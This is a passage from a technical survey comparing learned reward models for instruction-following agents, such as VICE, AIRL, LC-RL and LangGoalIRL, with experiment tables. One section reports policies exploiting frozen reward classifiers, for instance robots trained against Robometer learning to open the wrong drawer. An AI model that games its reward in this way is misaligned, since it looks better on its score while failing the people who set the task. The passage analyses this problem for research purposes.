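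Success examples alone don't determine the event probability, as Eysenbach and colleagues also point out. Suppose that 80 of 100 photographs of successes show the cup on the left half of the table, and the other 20 show it on the right. If the person who took them tried the left half 160 times and the right half 20 times, the left succeeded half the time and the right always did. If the person tried each half 100 times, the same photographs would make the left the better choice. VICE and similar methods assume, usually implicitly, that the person visited states about as often as they appear in the agent's data. That assumption fails when, for example, a person uses the shelf at eye level and the robot can more easily reach the one near the floor.

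### How a policy exploits a fixed classifier

A simpler method is to train a classifier once, on successes and a set of failures, and then freeze it. Such a classifier can be accurate on states like those in its training set and still make a bad reward, because training pushes the policy toward high outputs wherever they occur. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, attribute the problem to false positives. The agent learns to reach states that the classifier overrates, so those states come to dominate its experience.

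Suppose a classifier for "cup on the kitchen table" was trained only on photographs of success and of a robot moving at random. Its training data probably doesn't include the gripper holding a cup close to the camera, so that the cup only appears to stand on the table. If the classifier labels that view a success, the agent can learn to pose the cup there. A frozen classifier will keep rewarding this pose, whereas VICE adds it to the negative examples at the next update, which lowers its reward. However, updating the classifier this way also causes the mislabelling that AGILE's filter tries to limit.

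Much larger reward models have the same weakness. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained robot policies against Robometer, a frozen model that scores eight frames of an attempt against a written instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, and the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's true signal raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6 points, the latter within the margin of error. On a physical robot, the policies trained against Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before training.

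The usual checks did not reveal this problem, because success was rising and Robometer ranked a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, it ranked the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Most failures accomplish little and score low, so an attempt that opens any drawer scores well by comparison, and training makes such attempts more frequent. An exploited reward can therefore cause harm even while the agent improves at the real task.

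### What the VICE experiments found

Fu and colleagues first tested the queries with hand-written event probabilities that fall as the distance to a target grows. In HalfCheetah a simulated two-legged runner must reach a position, and in Lobber a robot arm must throw a block to one. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Task and query | Average distance | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, ANY | 1.35 | 0.97 |
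| HalfCheetah, ALL | 1.33 | 2.01 |
| Lobber, ANY | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Lobber, ALL | 0.59 | 0.36 |

ANY comes closer to the goal at its best moment and ALL is slightly closer on average, which fits the equations, but the evidence is thin. The differences in average distance and in Lobber's closest distance are far smaller than the variation between runs. HalfCheetah shows a larger gap in closest distance, but its closest distance under ALL exceeds its average distance, which is impossible if both figures describe the same attempts.

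The comparison of learned rewards is stronger. In Maze, a point must find its way to a goal using an overhead image. In Ant, a four-legged robot must crawl to a spot 3 metres away, and in Pusher, a robot arm must push a cylinder to a target. VICE received 1,000, 500 and 10,000 success states respectively. One baseline was a frozen classifier, trained on the same successes and on states from a random policy. Another agent received the true binary reward, 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The figures are final distances to the goal, so lower is better:

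| Task and query | Fixed classifier | VICE | True binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze, ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant, ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant, ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pusher, ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pusher, ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the ant ended about as far from the goal as it had started, or farther. With VICE, it got most of the way there. VICE also beat the true reward on Ant and Pusher, where the true reward is 0 until the agent happens to enter the goal region. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the learned probability, which can rise gradually as the agent approaches the goal. The true reward did better in Maze, where it was easy enough to find.

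ALL and ANY scored almost the same with VICE in all three tasks. This is unsurprising, because an agent that reaches the goal and stays there does well on both, and the researchers measured only the final distance. None of the tasks resembles "keep the door shut", where the condition must hold throughout. They therefore test the adversarial training but provide little evidence about the choice of query.

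VICE did not take language as input. Each run learned one event from one set of examples, and the researchers chose the query. To follow instructions, a system would need an event probability that also depends on the instruction, which AGILE's discriminator approximates. It would also need to infer the query from words such as "keep" and "touch". Many instructions also involve more than one event. "Put the cup on the kitchen table without entering the bedroom" combines an AT query for the cup with an ALL query for "the robot is outside the bedroom". Each event is visible in a single state, so single-state classifiers could enforce the instruction if the system split it up correctly. They still could not enforce "after closing the window", because it relates two events in time and needs some memory.

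### Example-based control after VICE

Later work mostly tried to reduce the data and practice VICE required and to make its reward easier to learn from. VICE had needed thousands of success images and millions of practice steps. Singh and colleagues reduced both for physical robots with VICE-RAQ, which reuses old experience and has a person label a few states during training. At regular intervals, the person is shown the recent state that the classifier rates highest and labels it as a success or not. Choosing the states where the classifier was least certain worked less well, since the aim is to catch false positives.

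Using VICE-RAQ, with 80 success images and 25 to 75 questions per task, a robot learned to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box and put a book on a shelf. Each task took one to four hours of practice, and the robot then succeeded in all ten test trials. VICE without the questions scored 0%, 100% and 60% on the three tasks, and a fixed classifier scored 0% on all of them. In VICE-RAQ the reward is log p at every step, as in the ALL query, although Fu and colleagues had expected the ANY query to be more widely useful.

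A discriminator can also separate the success images perfectly from everything the agent has done, so that all the agent's states score near zero and the reward gives no direction. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) show this in a maze in *MURAL*, and find that common ways of softening the discriminator can lead the agent to the wrong place. Their method measures how well the discriminator could fit each state as a success and how well as a failure. A state that resembles many known failures might have fits of 0.05 and 0.95, which give a reward of 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95) = 0.05. A state unlike anything seen before might fit either label at 0.9, which gives a reward of 0.5. The agent therefore has a reason to explore unfamiliar states, and the reward drops if they turn out to be useless.

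Eysenbach and colleagues removed the separate reward. Their method, recursive classification of examples, trains one classifier to predict from a state and action whether success will come later. Success examples are the positives, and the target for every other step comes partly from the classifier's own prediction for the next step. On seven simulated manipulation tasks with 200 success examples each, the method outperformed VICE and the other baselines, and it learned some tasks, such as hammering a nail, on which no baseline made progress. It still maximises the discounted sum, so it favours reaching the goal early and staying there.

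Examples of finished tasks don't show the agent how to reach the finished state. *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* (2024) uses a loaded dishwasher to illustrate this, and adds examples of simpler auxiliary tasks for the agent to practise. Tsao and colleagues instead train a discriminator on the agent's own history to separate the steps of successful attempts from those of failed ones, so it can reward the agent for approaching a cup long before the cup is in place. Adding new successes to the positive examples avoids VICE's mislabelling, but someone or something must judge whether each attempt succeeded. Adding the discriminator's signal to the plain success reward roughly halved the practice that a large pretrained robot policy needed to reach 90% success on four simulated tasks.

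Wu and colleagues' model takes a description of the task and a short run of recent camera images, and estimates the probability that the attempt will end in success. They train it on attempts labelled only as successes or failures, and retraining it on new attempts as the policy changed helped raise success rates on real robots by 20–26%. *EvoHIL* (2026) also updates its classifier during training, but takes new positive labels only from a person, so that the classifier's false positives cannot become positive training examples. It gives the reward only after several consecutive frames score above a high threshold. This rule amounts to a short ALL query inside an ANY query, because the goal can be reached at any time but must hold for several frames.

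## How does a reward over single steps work, and why not judge whole trajectories?

A discriminator that receives the whole trajectory could in principle enforce a condition such as "after closing the window", which a single-state classifier cannot. Researchers described such a discriminator in 2016, but it learned poorly in its first published tests. AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) applies the same formula to one step at a time. It has no memory of earlier steps, but it produces a reward that an agent can learn from.

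### One label per attempt

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, started from the ideal discriminator's output, p(τ) / (p(τ) + π(τ)), where p(τ) and π(τ) are the probabilities that the expert and the agent produce the trajectory. An ordinary discriminator has to learn this whole ratio from examples. But the policy gives the probability of each action, so the algorithm can work out the agent's part by multiplying those probabilities along the trajectory. (The environment's own probabilities appear in both p and π, and cancel.) Finn and colleagues filled in π(τ) and left only the expert's part to learn:

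D(τ) = exp f(τ) / ( exp f(τ) + π(τ) )

Here f(τ) is a learned score for the trajectory. They proved that training this discriminator and the policy together amounts to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method that Ziebart and colleagues used on taxi routes. They also expected steadier training than usual, because the best f does not depend on the current policy.

Their paper is purely theoretical. Fu, Luo and Levine ran the first experiments with the method, which they called GAN-GCL (for "guided cost learning", an earlier algorithm). They compared it with GAIL and AIRL on four simulated control tasks, with 50 demonstrations each. The scores are averages over five runs, and higher is better:

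| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | Half-Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL (whole trajectories) | −261.5 | 460.6 | −10.6 | −670.7 |
| GAIL (single steps) | −226.0 | 1358.7 | 140.2 | 1642.8 |
| AIRL (single steps) | −204.7 | 1238.6 | 139.1 | 1839.8 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1537.9 | 141.1 | 1811.2 |

GAN-GCL worked only on the pendulum, the simplest task. On Swimmer it did about as well as a random policy, which scored −11.5. Fu, Luo and Levine attribute the failure to high variance and overfitting, but don't measure the two separately. Some arithmetic shows why both are likely.

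If each demonstration lasts 1,000 steps, 50 demonstrations give a whole-trajectory discriminator 50 positive examples and a step-level discriminator 50,000. The real gain is smaller because neighbouring steps resemble each other, but a network can still memorise 50 sequences much more easily than 50,000 steps.

Small differences also compound over a long attempt. If the expert is 1% more likely than the agent to take each action in a demonstration, the ideal step-level discriminator outputs 0.502, barely above chance. Over 1,000 steps, the expert becomes 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times more likely than the agent to produce the whole sequence of actions, and the ideal whole-trajectory discriminator outputs 0.99995. It can therefore separate expert from agent almost perfectly even when the agent's individual actions are nearly right.

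Judging whole trajectories also makes the policy harder to train. If each step adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to the score, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 16. An action that improves the attempt by 1 point is hard to detect in that much noise, and averaging the noise down to 0.5 takes about 1,000 attempts. With a reward at each step, the learning algorithm can ignore the noise from the steps before the action.

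GAN-GCL may gain little from judging whole trajectories, despite this drawback. Finn and colleagues define a trajectory's score as a sum over its steps, as Ziebart and colleagues did. Such a sum has no more memory than a state-action discriminator. The formula for D would also work with a network that reads the whole sequence, but the theory does not require one.

### From the trajectory to the step

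AIRL replaces the trajectory in the formula with one state and one action:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / ( exp f(s, a) + π(a | s) )

VICE borrowed this form, with p_θ in place of exp f. The agent's reward simplifies in the same way, because D and 1 − D have the same denominator:

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

Suppose that exp f is 0.6 for some action and that the policy chooses this action with probability 0.2. Then D = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75, and the reward is log 0.75 − log 0.25 = ln 3, or about 1.10. The right-hand side gives the same number: ln 0.6 − ln 0.2 = −0.51 + 1.61 = 1.10. If the policy raises the probability to 0.6, D falls to 0.5 and the reward to 0. At a probability of 0.9 the reward is −0.41, so the agent loses by overusing the action. (The background section of the AIRL paper prints the trajectory version of this reward with its sign reversed. The algorithm and the proof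 have it the right way round.)

As in VICE, the second term rewards varied actions, so the reward summed along a trajectory is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Fu, Luo and Levine show that training D also adjusts f in the direction that maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning requires. This holds exactly only when the policy is optimal for the current f, and in practice the policy always lags behind f.

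Training follows the same loop as GAIL. Fu, Luo and Levine also include the agent's steps from the previous 20 rounds as negative examples, for both AIRL and GAN-GCL. Without them, the reward can fit only the latest policy and lose the signal it gave earlier ones. None of the four tasks involved instructions.

In the table, AIRL and GAIL are close to each other and to the expert. But *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists several later papers that used AIRL as a baseline and found it a weak imitator. Zhang, Liu and colleagues attribute part of this weakness to overfitting in the discriminator, a problem that moving to single steps had not removed. To fix this, they update the policy several times after each discriminator update, with a learning algorithm that reuses old experience. This made AIRL a better imitator, though they do not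 claim that it beats newer methods.

### Why the score becomes an advantage

If training succeeds completely, the policy matches the expert's policy π_E, and the discriminator can do no better than output ½ for every step. Setting D = ½ in the formula gives exp f(s, a) = π_E(a | s), and therefore

f(s, a) = log π_E(a | s)

A maximum-entropy expert chooses each action with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and V(s) is the value of the state before the choice. The difference Q − V is the action's *advantage*, so f converges to the expert's advantage function.

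An advantage compares an action with the alternatives in the same state. If the expert leaves the hall by the kitchen door 90% of the time and by the bedroom door 10% of the time, f is −0.11 for the kitchen door and −2.30 for the bedroom door. These scores rank the doors but don't measure whether the hall is a good place to be. In a corridor that allows only one move, f is log 1 = 0, whether the corridor leads to the table or to a dead end.

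GAIL's network outputs D directly, so once D is ½ everywhere, no reward remains. AIRL's network outputs f, and the formula combines f with the policy to get D. When D is ½ for both doors, their f scores are therefore still −0.11 and −2.30. Anyone who wants to reuse the reward has to keep only f, because the full reward f − log π has fallen to zero.

The same logarithm appears in ordinary imitation. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that a language model trained to copy expert text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time implicitly learns a reward for each token. Researchers can recover that reward from the trained model and use it for further reinforcement learning.

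### Splitting the score into reward and value

An advantage is a poor description of a task, because it mixes what the expert wants with the layout of the expert's surroundings. The kitchen door scores well only because the kitchen lies behind it. AIRL's full version therefore splits f into two learned functions:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The function g is meant to capture the reward, and h the value of each state. The formula has this form because, when each action has only one possible outcome in a given state, the advantage equals r + γV(s′) − V(s), so g can converge to the true reward r and h to V.

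In the hall, going through either door brings no reward in itself, so g can be 0 for both. Let h be 5.00 for the hall, 4.89 for the kitchen and 2.70 for the bedroom, with γ equal to 1. Going to the kitchen then scores 4.89 − 5.00 = −0.11 and going to the bedroom scores 2.70 − 5.00 = −2.30, as before, but the preference for the kitchen door now comes entirely from h. During training, h gives the agent early feedback about where each step leads, and afterwards the user can discard h and keep g.

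The formula alone does not guarantee this split, because g can represent the whole advantage by itself if it receives the action as well as the state. Fu, Luo and Levine prevent this by giving g only the state, which recovers the true reward under certain conditions.

### What a step-level reward adds

A step-level reward can score a robot differently for lowering a cup gently onto the kitchen table than for letting it fall the last few centimetres, whereas a goal-state classifier gives both the same score. It can also penalise each fast movement when the instruction includes "slowly", and it gives the agent feedback long before the cup reaches the table. However, it requires demonstrations of the whole task.

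The AIRL experiments hint that it can help to include actions in the reward. When g received the state without the action, the score fell from 1839.8 to 891.9 on Half-Cheetah and from 1238.6 to 1089.3 on Ant, and hardly changed on Swimmer. Fu, Luo and Levine do not explain the drop, but it would make sense if the demonstrators' reward depended partly on their actions.

Some methods give the discriminator the next state instead of the action. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies to imitate a teacher, contrasts its own discriminator with those of two such methods, GAIfO and AMP. Theirs receive a pair of successive states, while the one in *TAD* receives the robot's joint positions in a single frame. These show the robot's posture but not its speed, so a discriminator that receives nothing else cannot enforce "slowly". A pair of frames can show speed, and the demonstrations don't need recorded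 actions.

Seeing actions also gives the discriminator more ways to separate expert from agent for the wrong reason. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) trained GAIL on a table game in which a peg strikes a ball. The training was healthy by the usual measures, with the discriminator right 55–60% of the time, but the agent played badly. The researchers then took expert steps, changed only the distance between peg and ball, and rescored them with the discriminator. Its output varied only within a narrow range. They caution that the expert's actions stayed within about 0.2 metres per second while the agent's ranged up to 1.0, so the discriminator may have told them apart by the size of their actions alone. Such a reward teaches the agent to move gently but gives it little guidance on hitting the ball.

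A step-level reward cannot enforce an order, such as "kitchen first", or a count, such as "wipe the table three times", because it has no memory of earlier steps. *KlaskTron-IL* describes a history of observations as the natural next addition to its discriminator.

In text generation, the state already includes the history, whereas a robot's camera image has no record of earlier steps. In *rePIRL* (2026), which learns rewards for a language model's reasoning, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, so the reward for the next token can depend on any earlier one.

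### Judging segments and sequences after AIRL

Later work has eased the variance problem mostly by judging shorter pieces of a trajectory, or by using the score for something easier than training a policy step by step. *Adversarial Soft Advantage Fitting* (Barde, Pineau and colleagues, 2020) provides the cleanest comparison of different lengths. Its method, ASAF, replaces exp f(τ) in Finn and colleagues' formula with the probability of the trajectory under a second, learnable policy. Once the discriminator has trained for a while, that policy becomes the agent's new policy, so the method needs no separate reinforcement learning phase. The same formula works for complete trajectories, fixed-length windows and single steps, so experiments can vary the length while changing little else.

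On simple control tasks, all three versions quickly matched the expert, with windows of 32 to 200 steps. On harder tasks, including Half-Cheetah and Ant, episodes last 1,000 steps or vary widely in length because the simulated body falls over. Windows and single steps clearly beat complete trajectories on these tasks, where complete trajectories required several full episodes for every update. In Pommerman, a game in which players lay bombs, all three versions outperformed GAIL and AIRL.

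Judging whole trajectories can therefore work when they are short and the policy does not have to learn from a single final score. ASAF's score is still a product of separate action probabilities, so its longer versions have no memory either. Using shorter pieces has its own drawback, because the single-step version assumes that expert and agent visit the same states equally often, which is false until the agent has learned the task.

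Żołna and colleagues' whole-trajectory discriminator also worked well, but in a small grid world.

Since 2025 much of the work on sequences has moved to language models, where a trajectory is a written chain of reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a critic to tell a model's complete answers from an expert's. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, found that a discriminator often judged complete chains unreliably, and cut them into slices. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems, rewarding it for correct final answers and for slices that a smaller model judged sound. The length of the slices affected its accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition:

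| Slice length (tokens) | 160 | 320 | 560 | 800 | 960 | 1,440 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 57.4 | 61.3 | 61.4 | 61.0 | 59.3 | 56.8 |

Training on final answers alone gave 56.3%, so very long slices added almost nothing. Liu and colleagues explain that a short slice often contains no error to learn from, while a very long one usually contains at least one, so nearly all long slices get the same label. This problem is separate from variance, and it would affect robots too, because most long attempts by a half-trained agent break an instruction somewhere.

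Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, seem at first to contradict AIRL's lesson. They adapted AIRL to language models and compared a score at the last token only, at every 15th token and at every token. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, next to plain fine-tuning on the expert's solutions:

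| Model | Fine-tuning | Last token | Every 15th token | Every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 |

The single final score was best in seven of nine cases, across three models and three sets of problems. Fanconi and colleagues think that scoring every token amplifies the critic's mistakes. But their critic reads all the preceding text before it scores a token, so even its per-token scores take earlier steps into account, which AIRL's rewards do not. Their training method also averages an answer's scores into one number and assigns it to every token, so the model never learned which tokens had raised or lowered the reward. Providing that information is the main reason to score individual steps.

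The token scores did contain that information. When the researchers planted an error in a correct solution, the score dropped most sharply within one token of it in 48–66% of cases, depending on the model, against about 12% by chance. The experiment shows that a pretrained critic can make a single score per sequence workable, but not that step-by-step feedback is harmful when the learner uses it step by step. Liu and colleagues average their slice scores in the same way, and acknowledge that this can increase variance and obscure which steps deserve credit.

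A whole-trajectory score does not have to be traced back to individual steps if it is used only to rank finished plans. In *RAD-2*, a self-driving system by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), a planner proposes several complete routes for the next stretch of road, and a discriminator scores each one as a whole so that the car can follow the best. The system had 56% fewer collisions than strong planners without such a discriminator, although Gao and colleagues also used driving feedback to improve the planner itself. The discriminator learns from how simulated drives turn out, not from examples labelled "expert" or "agent", so it needs a simulator that can already score the outcome. Such a simulator is seldom available for an instruction in ordinary language.

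## Which kind of reward has done better on the same instructions?

Two studies have compared AGILE's goal-state reward with rewards learned from complete demonstrations on the same instructions. The rewards learned from demonstrations usually did better, often by a wide margin. But neither study varied only the reward's input, and neither scored the agent's route. The results are therefore mostly evidence about how easily an agent can learn from each kind of reward.

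### Fetching and carrying in simulated houses

In *From Language to Goals*, Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that would still work in a house the agent had never entered. Their method, LC-RL (language-conditioned reward learning), applies maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to many instructions at once. They tested it on 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts. About half the commands have the form "go to X" and the rest "move X to Y". The agent can step forward, turn, and pick up or drop an object, and it has 30 steps to finish. They left out step-by-step directions because these would remove the need to plan.

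LC-RL's reward network takes the command and the agent's view in four directions, and outputs one number. The formulas also allow the action as an input, but the network that Fu and colleagues describe doesn't use it. Each reward therefore depends on a single view, much as AGILE's discriminator scores a single state. But LC-RL trains its reward on every step of ten demonstrations per task, while AGILE uses only the states in which demonstrations end.

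For each task it draws, LC-RL computes the best policy under the current reward, then adjusts the reward as Ziebart and colleagues did, by comparing that policy's behaviour with the demonstrations. An exact solver computes the policy by working through every possible state of the house. This requires a complete map, but it prevents an agent's failure to explore from distorting the reward. After training, the reward takes only the view and the command as input.

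Fu and colleagues compared LC-RL with AGILE and with GAIL-Exact, a version of GAIL that uses the same exact solver. AGILE trained its policy with DQN (deep Q-network), a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error. They also trained one network to predict the true reward directly, as an upper limit. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs:

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, same houses | New houses, all tasks | New houses, "go to X" | New houses, "move X to Y" |
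|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 40.3 | 19.6 | 8.5 | 17.2 | 0.0 |
| AGILE | 18.0 | 16.8 | 15.1 | 30.6 | 0.0 |
| GAIL-Exact | 66.9 | 49.8 | 28.3 | 35.4 | 23.5 |
| LC-RL | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 32.1 |
| Regression on true reward | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 | 62.3 | 70.6 |

LC-RL and GAIL-Exact did equally well on the training tasks, but LC-RL did better in new houses. Fu and colleagues expected this, because GAIL's discriminator can guide an agent to imitate the expert without matching the true reward. The totals slightly overstate the gap, since no single mix of the two task types produces all of them. With an even mix, LC-RL would lead by about 6 points in new houses instead of 8.

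AGILE's low totals come mostly from the "move X to Y" tasks, which it never solved, even in training. On "go to X" in new houses, it came within 9 points of LC-RL. Its success rate on these commands also fell least between the training houses and the new ones, dropping by a quarter, while LC-RL's dropped by more than 40% and GAIL-Exact's by about half. AGILE's reward seems to have transferred what it learned about destinations fairly well to the new houses.

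The regression result also suggests that these tasks don't need a reward for intermediate steps. The true reward is 10 when the agent completes the task and zero before then, so a network trained to predict that reward is close to a goal-state classifier with perfect labels. This network beat LC-RL by 29 points in new houses, though the other methods had to infer the goal from examples, which is harder.

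The learned reward functions often mistakenly rewarded the agent for reaching the destination while it was still holding the object. Unlike the cloned policy, the reward network received no separate signal showing whether the agent was holding something and had to infer this from the view alone, which may have contributed to the error. Fu and colleagues cite the error to explain the lower scores on "move" tasks. However, on new tasks in familiar houses, LC-RL did better on "move" (56.7%) than on "go" (47.8%), so the error can't be the whole explanation.

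### The same reward without the exact solver

A robot in an unfamiliar house has no complete map, so Fu and colleagues also gave the finished rewards to a DQN agent, which had to discover by trial and error what they paid for. In some runs they added *reward shaping*, extra reward for moving to states from which the best policy would earn more. Computing this extra reward requires the map again, so it helps to diagnose the problem but would not solve it for a real robot. The figures are success rates in percent:

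| Reward | Solver | Training tasks | New tasks | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LC-RL | exact | 66.9 | 51.9 | 36.4 |
| LC-RL | DQN | 8.0 | 7.7 | 8.0 |
| LC-RL | DQN with shaping | 12.9 | 14.1 | 14.9 |
| Regression | exact | 86.1 | 74.1 | 65.7 |
| Regression | DQN | 7.5 | 8.3 | 9.2 |
| Regression | DQN with shaping | 54.7 | 58.9 | 57.5 |

Without shaping, DQN failed with both rewards. An agent acting at random almost never completes a task in 30 steps, so it almost never receives the large reward at the goal. Shaping solved most of this problem for the regressed reward but made little difference for the LC-RL reward.

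Fu and colleagues suggest that LC-RL's reward is also noisy, with small errors scattered around the house. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 10 and is 20 steps away, while a spot next to the agent wrongly gives 0.05 per step. With γ = 0.99, going to the goal is worth about 8.2, and standing on the spot for 30 steps is worth about 1.3. The exact solver compares the two values and heads for the goal. An agent that has never reached the goal has received reward only from the spot, so it stays there. Inverse reinforcement learning is unlikely to remove such errors, because they don't change the best policy.

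In new houses, LC-RL's reward with plain DQN did no better than behaviour cloning (8.0% against 8.5%). Its advantage over cloning therefore depended on the exact solver.

### Written directions in real buildings

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2021) trained an agent entirely by trial and error on human-written instructions. The dataset, Room-to-Room, contains 7,189 routes through 90 real buildings, which the agent sees as photographs taken from fixed viewpoints. Each route has three instructions, averaging 29 words each. A typical instruction is to go indoors, take the hallway to the living room and wait beside a purple wall. At each step, the agent moves to a neighbouring viewpoint or stops.

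Their base method is AIRL with the instruction as an extra input, and the policy trains on g, the part of AIRL's score that is meant to capture the reward. The full method, LangGoalIRL, adds a way of generating new instructions. Zhou and Small also adapted LC-RL to learn by trial and error, which made it nearly identical to their base method. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over eight runs:

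| Method | Reward | Training buildings | New buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE | goal state, yes or no | 23.1 | 25.3 |
| LC-RL, trial and error | single steps | 35.9 | 21.6 |
| Behaviour cloning | none | 44.5 | 30.0 |
| Base method | single steps | 44.9 | 30.8 |
| LangGoalIRL | single steps | 53.0 | 35.7 |

The base method easily beat AGILE, but its small differences from behaviour cloning were within the variation between runs. Switching from a goal-state reward to a step-level reward was therefore not enough to beat behaviour cloning. The gain over cloning came from adding generated instructions.

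LangGoalIRL produces these with a second network, which receives a trajectory and writes an instruction that fits it. The network includes a random element, so it can describe the same route in several ways. Zhou and Small use it for three purposes:

- **Rewording:** It writes two more instructions for each demonstration.
- **Relabelling:** It describes what the agent actually did, and the attempt becomes a positive example for the discriminator under this new description.
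- **Practice:** Its instructions become new commands for the agent to carry out.

For instance, if the agent was told to go to the kitchen but went to a bedroom, the network might write a new instruction describing the walk to the bedroom. The attempt is then a negative example for the original instruction and a positive example for the new one.

Zhou and Small tested every combination in the training buildings:

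| Rewording | Relabelling | Practice | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 44.9 |
| yes | no | no | 45.0 |
| no | yes | no | 42.7 |
| no | no | yes | 39.9 |
| yes | yes | no | 50.4 |
| yes | no | yes | 44.4 |
| no | yes | yes | 50.3 |
| yes | yes | yes | 53.0 |

Relabelling by itself made the agent slightly worse. The generated instructions then appeared only in positive examples, so the discriminator could recognise them by their wording and give a high reward whatever the agent did. Half of the discriminator's positive examples came from relabelled attempts, and these taught it little about behaviour. Adding rewording or practice fixes this because the agent also receives generated instructions as commands, and its attempts at them become negative examples, so the wording no longer reveals whether an example is positive.

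Also training the policy on its own relabelled attempts did much more damage, reducing success to 10.1% when neither rewording nor practice corrected the discriminator. The policy was learning from rewards that the discriminator gave for the wording alone.

Practice without relabelling also did harm, because the discriminator had to judge instructions unlike those in its positive examples. Zhou and Small conclude that the reward's ability to handle new instructions matters most. This is a separate question from whether the reward judges states or steps. A similar generator could also write instructions for the states in which AGILE's agent stops, but Zhou and Small did not try this.

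Further training raised LangGoalIRL's success in new buildings from 35.7% to 49.1% without any human instructions or demonstrations from those buildings. A policy that ignored instructions first produced 15,000 plausible walks, and the generator described each one. The agent then trained on these pairs of walks and descriptions as if they were demonstrations. When the walks came from a policy that chose randomly among unvisited viewpoints, success reached only 34.7%.

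### Other differences between the methods

Zhou and Small report that LangGoalIRL improved on AGILE by 129% in the training buildings. The reward accounts for only part of this gain, because LangGoalIRL also had the generated instructions. The base method is a fairer comparison, and its success rate was still nearly double AGILE's. Zhou and Small suggest this may be because AGILE's reward is binary and sparse, so the agent gets no feedback until it reaches a state the discriminator accepts. Bahdanau and colleagues expected a graded reward to work too, so this weakness may not apply to every goal-state discriminator.

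In the simulated houses, AGILE trained with DQN, while LC-RL and GAIL-Exact trained with the exact solver. Fu and colleagues present AGILE's result as evidence of the gap between the two solvers. DQN without reward shaping solved fewer than 10% of tasks even with a reward model trained by regression on the true reward, so AGILE's agent had little chance of completing the harder tasks during training. Nobody ran a goal-state discriminator with the exact solver, which would separate the effect of the reward from that of the solver.

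AGILE also had fewer examples than it needs. In its own 5 × 5 grid, it reached only about 60% with eight goal states per instruction. In Room-to-Room it had one per instruction, while the step-level discriminators could learn from every step of the same demonstrations. This is an advantage of step-level rewards when demonstrations are available. But examples of finished states are often easier to collect than demonstrations, and neither study gave AGILE more of them to compensate.

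Network design also affected the scores. The trial-and-error version of LC-RL differs from Zhou and Small's base method mainly in how it combines the instruction with the state. The base method can give more weight to the words that matter in the current state, and it scored 9 points higher in the training buildings. In new buildings, AGILE did slightly better than this version of LC-RL. Scores in new buildings depend on how well each policy carried over, because the agents did not retrain on their rewards there. In the simulated houses, the exact solver computed a new policy for each new house.

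Finally, neither study isolated the effect of the reward's input. LC-RL's network scored one view at a time, although it was trained on whole demonstrations. In Zhou and Small's experiments, the "state" was a summary of every view so far, produced by a recurrent network they had pretrained. All the methods used this summary, so even AGILE's discriminator, which was designed to classify goal states, received some information about the route.

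### Scoring a route by its end point

Although the instructions describe routes, Zhou and Small counted an attempt as successful if the agent stopped within 3 metres of the goal. An agent told to take the hallway to the living room could therefore go through the kitchen and still succeed. Researchers have since developed measures of path fidelity, which compare the route taken with the one described.

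The training data has a similar limitation. Each route in Room-to-Room is the shortest path between two viewpoints, and people wrote the instructions afterwards. A discriminator therefore never has to learn that an instruction can require a longer route. An agent that works out the destination and takes the shortest path will usually follow the described route, even if it ignores what the instruction says about the hallway.

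The commands in Fu and colleagues' experiments don't mention a route, so a state showing where the agent and the object are is enough to judge both "go to X" and "move X to Y".

Both studies therefore tested whether an agent can learn to reach the right place. They give some evidence that complete demonstrations make this easier, especially when training examples are scarce and the agent rarely succeeds by chance. They can't show whether a step-level reward is better at making an agent follow a specified route, because an agent could score perfectly in either study without following one.

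### Newer comparisons

Later studies compare rewards under more similar conditions, but they still define tasks by an outcome, such as an open drawer. Most of these studies use pretrained models as rewards and start from policies that can already do part of the task.

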